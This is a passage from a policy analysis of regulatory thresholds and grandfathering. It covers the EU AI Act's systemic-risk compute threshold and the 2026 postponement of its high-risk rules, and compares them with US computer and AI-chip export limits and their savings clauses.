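If the threshold rises and status follows the current threshold, the provider of a model that falls below it can drop the extra duties for systemic-risk models and keep only the ordinary ones. If the model is open-source, the provider may also regain the exemption from documentation duties. The Commission could still keep the model in the systemic-risk category by designating it or by showing that it has high-impact capabilities, but it could no longer rely on the compute threshold.

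If a model keeps its systemic-risk status after the threshold rises, its provider keeps all the extra duties and has no formal procedure for asking to be released. A competitor could then train a new model with the same compute, or with three times as much, and have none of those duties. The older model would carry the heavier duties, which is the opposite of grandfathering. This would also fit badly with the Commission's statement that "most advanced" is a moving level, and with its duty under Article 52 to keep a public list of systemic-risk models up to date. Status therefore probably follows the current threshold, at least when the threshold rises.

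The articles do not specify what happens to duties a provider has not yet met when its model loses systemic-risk status. If a serious incident happened a week before the threshold rose and the provider had not yet reported it, the Commission could argue that the duty to report arose while the model still had that status. The provider could answer that it no longer has that duty. A sentence in the delegated act could settle this.

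The stakes are higher when the threshold is lowered, because a provider that had followed every rule would owe new duties. If a model's status depends on the threshold currently in force, the provider of a model between the new and old thresholds must notify the Commission within two weeks. It isn't clear whether the two weeks start when the new threshold takes effect or earlier, when the objection period ends and the provider knows that its model will be covered. The safety duties apply as soon as the model meets the requirement, so they would apply in full to existing models, with no grace period.

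The provider could object that it planned the training run around the old threshold, and legislators assumed such planning when they wrote the two-week rule. But under the guidelines, a model's status can already change after release, since providers must keep counting compute and notify if the total later passes the threshold. Based on the text alone, a lower threshold looks more likely to apply to existing models than to exempt them, though no court has considered the question.

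A rebuttal would soften the result. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that has been on sale for two years is unlikely to match the most advanced models, and its provider could argue this in the notification. The provider would still have to meet the obligations until the Commission agreed.

Legacy models, those released before the 2025 cut-off, would get an unintended advantage. If a lower threshold newly covered one before August 2027, its provider would apparently have until then to comply, while the provider of a model released a month after the cut-off would get no such grace period.

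The Commission could fill the gap in the delegated act. Delaying the start date for everyone seems legally safe. Exempting existing models is more doubtful, because Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend thresholds and add benchmarks but does not mention transition rules. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that delegated acts can amend or add only non-essential elements of a law. The Commission might get around this by grandfathering existing models through two thresholds, one for models released before a certain date and another for later ones.

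These rules also affect when firms release models. A developer gains nothing by releasing a model just before a lower threshold takes effect if the threshold will cover the model anyway. If a developer expects the threshold to rise, it has an incentive to delay a European launch for a few months until the duties no longer apply.

### Changing what counts as training compute

The Commission can also change which models meet the threshold by changing how providers count training compute, which does not require a delegated act. The Act defines training compute as all compute used to improve a model's abilities before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The detailed counting rules are in the guidelines, which the Commission can amend on its own, with no objection period.

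Under the current guidelines, a developer that generates 100 artificial examples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It does not have to count safety tests, research experiments that only informed its staff, or the training of a larger model whose outputs it used to train a smaller one. The last exclusion can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. For example, a developer might spend 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a small model, including the compute for generating training examples with a larger model that itself took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The small model is currently below the threshold. If the Commission decided to include the larger model's training, the total would be 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the threshold.

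The procedure guarantees developers some notice when the threshold changes, but not when the method of counting compute changes. A provider could challenge a new counting rule in court as contrary to the Act, but the Commission would enforce the Act using its own method until the court ruled.

Raising the threshold would also loosen the rules for companies that modify other developers' models. If a company does not know the original systemic-risk model's compute, its fallback limit is a third of the legal threshold. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, that limit would presumably rise tenfold, to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

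### The dispute over 10^25

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold even before the duties began, hoping to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold, together with a mechanism for rebuttal. The Act already lets providers contest the presumption, so these experts presumably wanted a fuller or more usable procedure. The Commission planned to brief governments at a meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, which it could do through a delegated act.

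Raising the threshold frees every model below the new number at once, without any work by providers, but it can free a dangerous model by mistake. Improving rebuttal instead keeps the Commission's attention on each model, but every provider has to collect evidence and officials have to read it. Case-by-case review is manageable with a handful of models above the threshold, but with dozens it could take up staff the AI Office needs for examining the leading models.

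The argument against raising the threshold is that a model does not become less dangerous when someone else trains a better one. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could help a user carry out a cyberattack in 2025, it can still do so in 2027. Those who favour raising the threshold can point to Heim and Koessler's argument that defences may improve in the meantime. The Act's definition supports raising the threshold because it compares models with the most advanced ones, though the Commission could still designate an older model whose impact remained large.

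In early 2026 the Commission listed its priorities for the rules that supplement the Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that enforcement procedures for general-purpose models were a priority and that the criteria for designating systemic-risk models had become a lower one. LexisNexis, summarising the same document, also listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority. The two accounts are compatible because the Commission changes the compute threshold and the designation criteria under separate powers. It was unclear whether the lower-priority items would come later in 2026 or not that year.

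Despite a review, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold by April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Experts and governments had urged an update. He wrote that the threshold reflected the technology of late 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months.

Counts of the models already above the threshold vary. Most rely on estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, because many developers do not publish their figures. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology website, gave Epoch's total as 12 in April 2026. A few weeks later, Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put it at more than 30. Developers are very unlikely to have released that many new models in that time, so the two figures probably include different kinds of estimate, and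 neither is a count of models on the EU market. The Commission's list would be a better guide, though it would omit any model whose provider had won an exception.

The gap matters less for the coming years, when the number of models under the presumption will probably grow steeply. On the median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, raising the threshold tenfold would roughly halve that number at the end of 2028.

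The EU's 2026 amendments did not change the compute threshold, which was still 10^25 floating-point operations on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission could begin to fine providers. No amendment has become public since. According to Mätzler, when the AI Office sent its first formal questions in August, it expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the systemic-risk criteria. If the Commission adopted a higher threshold in December 2026, under the ordinary procedure it would enter into force around the beginning of April 2027, four months before the deadline for legacy models. Providers of legacy models between the old and new thresholds might then never have to meet the systemic-risk duties.

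## The EU's 2026 postponement of its high-risk AI rules

The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change its compute threshold. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, regardless of its training compute. One group of high-risk systems is those for uses that the Act lists, including hiring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and border control. The other is AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. Providers of both must meet requirements on training data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Before selling a system, they must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that it meets those requirements.

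Legislators changed the dates in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July, when it was signed. European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the adoption date, but Parliament had not yet held its final vote by then. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the original rules would have begun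 to apply to hiring tools. For eleven weeks after the provisional deal, companies knew that a postponement was likely but could not rely on it.

### Why legislators moved the dates

The EU postponed the rules mainly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the rules it covers. Without one, the company has to decide for itself what, for example, adequate human oversight means, and defend that decision to a regulator. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, after the EU had moved the dates, and the rest were still in development.

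Member states were also late to set up the authorities that will supervise the rules and the bodies that will carry out conformity assessments. Legislators concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised companies' costs more than was justified.

The European Commission's original proposal of 19 November 2025, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), tied the start date to progress on the standards. The Commission would decide when enough standards or other guidance existed. The rules would apply to listed uses six months after that decision, and no later than 2 December 2027. They would apply to regulated products twelve months after it, and no later than 2 August 2028. If the Commission had made the decision in December 2026, the rules for hiring tools, a listed use, would have started in June 2027.

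Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates, as Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported. They chose the latest dates the Commission had proposed. Companies can now plan around known dates, but the rules will not start sooner if the standards arrive early.

### The exemption that moved too

The original Article 111(2) of the Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market or in use before 2 August 2026, unless their design changed significantly after that date. The amended version replaces that date with the date on which the high-risk rules start to apply. The postponement therefore also gave companies more time to bring systems to market under this exemption.

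Under the original dates, a company launching a hiring tool in March 2027 would have had to comply from the first day, because the rules would have begun seven months earlier. Under the new dates, the rules begin nine months after the launch, and the tool stays exempt until the company significantly changes its design.

| System | Launch | Original dates | New dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | June 2026 | Exempt until redesigned | Exempt until redesigned |
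| Hiring tool | March 2027 | Covered from launch | Exempt until redesigned |
| Hiring tool | January 2028 | Covered from launch | Covered from launch |
| Medical device with high-risk AI | March 2027 | Covered from August 2027 | Exempt until redesigned |

The last row shows a larger shift than the one-year delay to the duties. The original cut-off of 2 August 2026 applied to all high-risk systems, although the duties for regulated products began a year later. A device launched between those dates would have had to comply in August 2027. If the cut-off for such products is now the date their duties begin, it has moved by two years.

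That is the natural reading, but the wording is imprecise. Legislators tied the cut-off to the start of "Chapter III", and different parts of that chapter start on different dates. The part on bodies that certify systems has applied since August 2025. A court would probably use the date when the main duties begin for the type of system in question.

The exemption has no end date for private companies, so it is grandfathering in the ordinary sense, although legislators call it a grace period in the preamble. They explain there that it applies to a "type and model" of system, not to each copy, so a company that lawfully sold or put into service one unit before the cut-off can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A vendor could install its hiring tool for one customer in November 2027 and sell the unchanged product to hundreds more in 2030. Employers who use it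 would also be exempt, because Article 111(2) covers everyone who operates the system. Data protection law and the Act's outright bans would still apply.

The type-and-model concept suits lifts and medical scanners better than software, which developers may update every week. Under the preamble, the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged", but under the binding article only a significant change ends it, so small updates should be safe. Replacing the general-purpose model inside a hiring tool with a newer one is harder to classify, because the tool may rank applicants differently while looking the same to its users. When the Commission proposed the amendments, it was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. Until these questions are settled, a vendor has a reason to leave an exempt tool unchanged, which is why Huber objects to any trigger that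 the owner controls.

Legislators could have moved the start of the rules and left the cut-off at 2 August 2026. The March 2027 hiring tool would then have had until December 2027 to comply, and nobody would have gained a permanent exemption by launching during the delay. The original law already worked this way for regulated products. But vendors would have had to design tools in 2027 to meet requirements that no standard yet explained, or rework them later. The Commission did not weigh these alternatives in an impact assessment. It considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options it could meaningfully compare.

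### Systems used by public authorities

The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and the authorities that use them must comply by then, even if the design has not changed. A bank could keep using a credit-scoring tool dating from March 2027 indefinitely, but a welfare office using a similar tool to assess claims would have to comply by 2030.

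Legislators did not move the date when the exemption ends, so the postponement shortened the time between the start of the rules and that date. For listed uses, that period fell from four years to two years and eight months. An authority that bought a system before August 2026 still has the same total time to comply.

The deadline depends on whether the system is "intended to be used" by public authorities. If a vendor sells the same hiring tool to supermarkets and ministries, it probably has to bring the ministries' version into line by 2030, and may find it cheaper to upgrade both. If the vendor never intended the tool for public authorities and a city council buys it anyway, the vendor could argue that the deadline does not apply. AI components of the EU's own large IT systems have a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 if they were in place before 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendments did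 not change that date either.

### Four months to mark AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect that AI made it. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, as originally scheduled, but the new Article 111(4) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026.

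The length of that period was a compromise. The Commission had proposed six months, to 2 February 2027, because providers would have to add marking to systems they had already built. Parliament's negotiating position of 26 March was three months, to 2 November 2026 (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, press release). The final date, 2 December 2026, fell between the two. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* describes the result as a cut from six months to three, but 2 August to 2 December is four months, which is also the figure legislators give in the regulation.

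A developer that released an image generator in July 2026 therefore had four more months to comply than one that released in August. That is a weak reason to hurry a launch, especially as the EU published the final text only nine days before the cut-off.

The same regulation also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applied to both existing and new systems from 2 December 2026. By contrast, legislators gave existing systems an indefinite exemption from the high-risk rules and four months to start marking content.

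### Supporters and critics

Supporters presented the delay as a way to make the law workable. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish conservative who led the file for Parliament's internal market committee, told MEPs that they were "pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and reducing red tape. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who led it for the civil liberties committee, stressed legal certainty and said the Act's structure would survive, according to a European Parliament press release on the final vote. Banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, also welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

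Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) cites critics' view that Europe was giving in to Big Tech. *AI trilogue* (2026), by Greens/EFA, the Green group in Parliament, blames the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, for holding up the final negotiations by trying to exempt German industry. Machinery makers got more than a delay, since most of the Act no longer applies to their products. The Commission will instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

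Parliament backed its negotiating position in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and approved the final text in June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Support fell, but both votes were on the whole package, so they do not measure opposition to the delay itself.

The most specific criticism of the exemption came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). In their joint opinion of January 2026, they warned that the later cut-off would let more high-risk systems count as "legacy" systems, and noted that they had opposed exempting existing systems in 2021. They accepted that some causes of the delay were outside the Commission's control, but asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for duties such as transparency, which would have limited the delay to the duties that most needed standards. Legislators postponed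 the main provider and deployer duties together.

### Whether the delay rewards firms that wait

A vendor that finished its compliance work by August 2026 paid for work that a rival launching in March 2027 may never need. The vendor will still need that work when it next redesigns its product, and cautious customers may prefer a tool with full documentation. But the vendor did the work without standards, so it may have to redo part of it.

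Keeping the date would have been unfair in a different way, since companies did not cause the delay in the standards. A vendor that had tried in good faith to prepare could still have been unsure in August 2026 whether it had done enough. This is a good argument for more time, but it does not justify permanently exempting products launched during the extension.

The exemption also affects how companies will treat the next deadline. Suppose a vendor plans to launch a hiring tool in early 2028, just after the rules start. Preparing on time costs €1 million. If the vendor waits and the deadline doesn't change, rushed work and lost sales raise the cost to €1.5 million. If it waits and legislators postpone the rules by another year, the exemption's cut-off also moves, so the tool launches early enough to be exempt and the vendor pays nothing.

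If p is the probability of a second postponement, waiting costs €1.5 million × (1 − p) on average, which is less than the €1 million cost of preparing when p is more than one third. A vendor that put the chance at 20% would prepare, because waiting would cost €1.2 million on average. If the 2026 postponement led it to raise its estimate to 40%, waiting would cost €0.9 million on average, and it would wait. These figures are illustrative, but companies can now base their estimates on one actual postponement.

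If the cut-off were fixed at 2 August 2026, a second postponement would only defer the €1 million. A vendor that waited would then pay €1 million if the rules were postponed again and €1.5 million if they were not, so it would gain nothing except the interest saved. Waiting is profitable more because the cut-off moves than because the rules are delayed. Exemptions for old power plants have given owners a similar reason to keep existing equipment running for decades.

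Whether vendors expect another postponement will depend largely on progress with the standards. Legislators wrote that the Commission should have standards and guidance ready "in due time", but the December 2027 date no longer depends on them. By October 2026, a little over thirteen months before that date, CEN and CENELEC had published one standard.

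## US computer export limits in the 1990s

The EU has not yet changed its compute threshold, but the United States changed a comparable one seven times between 1993 and 2002. The US government required licences to export computers above a set speed to many countries, long before it restricted exports of AI chips in 2022. It wanted to keep fast machines away from foreign weapons designers while letting American firms sell ordinary computers abroad.

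Officials rated each computer by its "composite theoretical performance", an estimate of the most operations its hardware could perform in a second. Ratings were given in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A manufacturer could calculate the rating before selling any machines, much as an AI developer can estimate training compute before training a model.

In January 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers, which Congress's audit agency describes in GAO's *Export Controls* (2000):

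- **Tier 1**, mainly Western Europe and Japan, could buy computers of any speed without a licence.
- **Tier 2**, much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe, needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3**, 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.
- **Tier 4**, including Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost nothing.

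### The wait that Congress added

Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a Tier 3 buyer was civilian. In 1996 IBM and Silicon Graphics sold computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, and both said they had not known what the sites were. Reports that Russia and China had got around the controls led Congress to tighten them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). President Clinton signed the changes into law on 18 November 1997 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998.

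From then on, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to Tier 3, even to a civilian buyer. Other departments, including Defense and Energy, had ten days to object, and any objection meant the exporter needed a licence. Commerce put this into effect in February 1998, eleven weeks after the signing, with a savings clause for certain shipments already in transit, according to the department's *Commerce Implements National Defense Authorization Act Provisions on High Performance Computers*.

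The President could change the 2,000 MTOPS notice level only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold such computers, every potential military use of them, and how those uses would affect national security. Computer makers asked Congress to cut the wait to 30 days and accepted 60 as a compromise (Baumgartner, 2005, *Computer Export Controls*). A House bill, *HR 3680*, would have replaced "180" with "30". The U.S. Code now sets the wait at 60 days, which applies to reports sent from 30 October 2000.

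The Commerce Department could change the licence limit for civilian buyers without the wait, so a single announcement took effect in stages. All levels in the table are in MTOPS.

| Announced | Tier 2 licence limit | Tier 3 licence limit, civilian buyers | Tier 3 notice level | Notice level in force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 (added by Congress) | February 1998 |
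| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 23 January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 14 August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | None | 85,000 | 85,000 | 20 March 2001 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 | 190,000 | Late February 2002 at the earliest |

The licence limit for military buyers in Tier 3 rose with the notice level until August 2000, when the President replaced the two licence limits with one. In January 2001 Commerce merged Tier 2 into Tier 1, according to its Bureau of Export Administration (2001), which ran the controls.

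The notice level of 6,500 MTOPS was in force for 204 days, only slightly longer than the 180-day wait before it took effect. The 28,000 MTOPS level lasted about three weeks. The President sent the report on that level on 30 August 2000, under the old 180-day rule, so it took effect around 26 February 2001. The next increase required a wait of only 60 days and replaced it on 20 March.

### Apple's Power Mac G4

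Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for professionals, on 31 August 1999. The 450 MHz model was rated at 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie. That was far below the licence limit for Tier 2 and for civilian buyers in Tier 3, but above the notice level of 2,000.

President Clinton had sent Congress the report on the higher notice level five weeks before the G4's launch. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) explains that officials chose 6,500 because they considered computers up to that speed too widely available to control. The law still required officials to control them until 23 January 2000, so the G4 was subject to the old limit for its first 145 days on sale, although the government had publicly stopped defending it.

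Before shipping a G4 to a civilian buyer in Tier 3, the exporter had to file a form naming the buyer and wait up to ten days for objections. Sales to China could also need a certificate from the Chinese government, which took two to six weeks. The form took about 45 minutes. The bigger obstacle was that exporters had to name the final user before shipping a computer, but shops stock computers before they know who will buy them. MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000) quotes an Associated Press report that Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries until January.

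The Commerce Department ran the export control system. A sale to a civilian buyer required a notice, and a licence only if a department objected. Later accounts exaggerate the restriction. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* describes a Pentagon ban and repeats the claim that the computer was classified as a weapon. The regulation set the level that took effect in January 2000 at 6,500 MTOPS, not the 28,000 that TechJunkie gives.

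The delay may have cost Apple little, because computers it could not sell in China could go to customers already waiting elsewhere. The Mac Observer (1999) reported from Apple's earnings call that Apple received more than 150,000 orders for the G4 in its launch quarter but shipped only 64,000 because Motorola could not make enough processors.

With a 60-day wait, the new level would have taken effect on about 24 September, less than four weeks after the launch. With a 30-day wait, it would have taken effect six days before the launch. The wait was only part of the problem, because the notice level was still the 2,000 MTOPS that officials had chosen for military buyers in 1996, and the President did not send Congress a report to raise it until July 1999. An earlier report would have spared the G4 even under the 180-day rule.

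### Setting limits by forecast

The long wait encouraged officials to set limits for computers that did not yet exist. Dan Hoydysh, who represented computer makers, explained the problem at the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000). Government departments took at least three months to agree on a limit, and the wait added another six, so the industry had to forecast products nine months to a year ahead. He said the 1999 forecast missed the G4 because it arrived sooner than expected.

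The next forecast already looked too low when the President announced the new level. In February 2000 CCRE's *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export*, a statement from Hoydysh's coalition, pointed out that a business server with four of Intel's coming Itanium chips would rate 23,731 MTOPS, above the new notice level of 12,500 due in August. Officials set the following level, 28,000, just above the rating of an eight-processor computer that they expected to be common in early 2001.

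Harold Johnson of GAO told the senators that the government was relaxing controls based on anticipated rather than actual sales. Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the hearing, called this "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because the forecasts came from the companies that wanted to sell the computers.

The 2002 increase bore out their concern. The President's report to Congress predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors, rated close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten manufacturers. When GAO's auditors contacted the manufacturers for *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was making such a server, and some of the others had no plans to. Commerce had not independently checked the industry's claims. There was also little sign of pent-up demand. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15.

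The increase also left US controls looser than those of its partners. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, still had a control level of 28,000 MTOPS.

The threshold was too low in 1999 and, on GAO's evidence, too high in 2002. The procedure was the main cause of only the first error. By 2002 the wait was just 60 days, and the forecast, which looked only a few months ahead, was wrong because nobody had tested it. Because the wait was shorter, exporters could already ship the computers without a licence or notice when, on 2 August 2002, GAO published its finding that the increase was premature, seven months after the President's report.

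The government never lowered the level in these years, so it is harder to say whether a slow procedure would also have held back a tighter limit. The statute delays any "new" level, higher or lower. But Commerce could tighten its own licence limits by regulation without advance notice, since the usual requirements for public comment and delayed effect do not apply to military and foreign affairs rules. Congress also set no waiting period for adding a country to the Tier 3 list, while a removal takes effect 120 days after a report. In practice the wait slowed relaxation much more than it would have slowed tightening. The EU has no such shortcut for its compute threshold, and a change in either direction normally takes effect nearly four months after adoption.

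### The case for making relaxation slow

Some who wanted a long wait accepted that the limits would have to rise but were concerned that nobody else would examine the President's reasons. Johnson testified that GAO did not need six months to review a new level but that 30 days would be too short for Congress. His team had spent about eight weeks on the February 2000 change and expected to need four to six more. Thompson worried that a 30-day period could run out while Congress was away. The 60-day rule deals with this by not counting days after Congress has adjourned for the session.

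Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear arms control, argued that delays cost the industry little. He said Tier 3 countries took about 5% of American exports of high-performance computers and the government approved more than 90% of licence applications. Hoydysh put the Tier 3 share at 10 to 15% of sales, depending on the company, and expected the Chinese market to grow. He stressed that customers wanted delivery within days, so a foreign rival with no paperwork could win a sale that the US government would eventually have approved.

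The waiting period did not get Congress the analysis it had asked for. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new level, and did not assess what any of them meant for national security. GAO criticised the justifications for the 1999 and 2002 increases on similar grounds, but every increase in the table went ahead.

### Whether MTOPS still meant anything

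According to GAO, government experts and industry representatives agreed by December 2000 that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid way to decide which computers needed a licence. The rating depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and left out how fast a computer could fetch data from memory and how its parts were connected. Specialists who met in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, so two computers that performed equally well could fall on opposite sides of a limit.

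A buyer could also get around the limit by linking many small computers into a cluster. When the licence limit was 28,000 MTOPS, people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. A research centre in India, a Tier 3 country, had a cluster too. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security".

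Clusters were harder to run than to build, however, because their owners had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would have automated. In 2002 GAO criticized the government's new limit on these grounds, arguing that it would let countries buy machines they had struggled to assemble. The State Department replied that clusters had made computers impossible to control effectively, but a Defense Department analysis had found that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. If Defense was right, the controls could still slow a foreign weapons programme but not stop it.

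A more basic objection was that officials tied the limit to the market rather than to danger. Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS limit reflected what the government thought it could control. Computers at or below that level met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The Department of Energy had concluded in 2001 that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The limits of the late 1990s were therefore out of date relative to the computers on sale, but not relative to what a computer could help someone build.

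### A new measure in 2006

Replacing MTOPS took much longer than changing the threshold. Commerce argued in 2002 that it needed a change in the law to drop MTOPS, because Congress had written the unit into the statute. The Wassenaar countries agreed on a new formula in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) adopted it for the United States the following April, more than five years after GAO called MTOPS invalid. Congress had not amended the statute's section on computer exports since 2000, and the section still refers to MTOPS.

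The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts floating-point operations, which regulators now also use to measure AI training. For each processor, the exporter takes the maximum number of 64-bit floating-point operations per second and multiplies it by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, or by 0.3 if it is not. The exporter then adds up the results and expresses the total in trillions, or weighted teraflops. A computer with 1,000 non-vector processors, each capable of 5 billion operations per second, would rate 1.5. The rating is still a theoretical maximum that ignores how quickly memory can supply data.

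The old reporting problems also continued. In June 2006 GAO reviewed the President's justification for the threshold in the new unit and concluded that it did not fully address the requirements of the 1998 act (*President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*, 2006). The 60-day waiting period also stayed in place. The Wassenaar countries agreed on a higher limit in December 2009, but the President's report did not reach Congress until 7 February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The waiting period therefore began fourteen months after the agreement.

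## Savings clauses in US chip export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, can put a new chip threshold into force on the day of publication. When the United States began restricting exports of AI chips in October 2022, it did not have to report to Congress and wait, although it had to do so when it raised its computer limits in the 1990s.

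The table lists the main rules and the relief each provided, with dates from the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of new regulations.

| Rule | Change | Published | In force | Savings clause or other relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for China if processing performance is 4,800 or more and links run at 600 GB/s or more | 13 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 for the chip limit | Goods in transit on 7 October, if exported before 7 November |
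| October 2023 | Link speed dropped, performance density added | 25 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | No clause in the usual place, but a month between release and start |
| April 2024 corrections | Same numbers, some controls restored | 4 April 2024 | 4 April 2024 | Goods in transit on 4 April under actual orders, if exported before 6 May |
| January 2025, AI Diffusion Rule | Licence needed worldwide for the most powerful chips | 15 January 2025 | 13 January 2025 | Most duties from 15 May |
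| January 2025, due diligence | Chip factories must treat certain chips as above the limit unless an exception applies | 16 January 2025 | 16 January 2025 | New duties from 31 January |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for China below 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | 15 January 2026 | 15 January 2026 | None |

Processing performance is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, so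 the speed of the links between chips matters too.

### Goods already on the dock

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (April 2024) corrected mistakes in the October 2023 rules. One mistake had removed several older controls from computers that contained restricted chips, so exporters no longer needed a licence to send those computers to many countries. The correction restored the controls, but by then an exporter who had relied on the mistake could already have had a computer on its way to a port.

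The savings clause covered goods that, on 4 April, were on a dock for loading, on a lighter (a boat that carries cargo out to a ship), aboard the exporting ship or aircraft, or on their way to the port. They also had to be moving "pursuant to actual orders" from abroad. These goods could still be exported under the old rules if they left before 6 May, which gave exporters 32 days to ship them.

Officials stated the deadline in two slightly different ways. Under one sentence, goods can leave without a licence if they do so "before" 6 May, while the next requires a licence for goods that have not left before midnight "on" 6 May. Cargo on a ship that sailed on the afternoon of 6 May was late under the first sentence and arguably in time under the second. The 2022 clause has the same inconsistency.

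The 2024 clause required actual orders, which the 2022 clause did not mention. This requirement mattered more in 2024 because exporters had advance warning. Officials released the rule on 29 March, six days before the cut-off, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing*. Without the requirement, a company could have spent those days moving unsold stock to the dock. In 2022, officials released the rule on the cut-off date, 7 October.

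The 2022 dates left a different gap because the chip limit did not start until 21 October, but the savings clause covered only goods in transit on 7 October. Chips could leave under the old rules during those two weeks unless another restriction applied. On a literal reading, though, a chip that reached the dock on 20 October and was still there the next day needed a licence.

The October 2023 rule has no savings clause in the part where the 2022 and 2024 rules have theirs. Exporters instead had a month's lead time, which is more generous than a savings clause because they could sell and ship stock that was in a warehouse when officials released the rule.

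### A shipment, not a product

Suppose a company holds 10,000 chips of a model that has just become subject to a licence requirement. It has 1,000 on the dock to fill foreign orders and 9,000 in a warehouse. Under the 2024 clause, it can export the 1,000 without a licence but needs one for the rest. Under an exemption like the one in Article 111(2) of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems already on the market, it could sell all 10,000 and keep making the same design for years.

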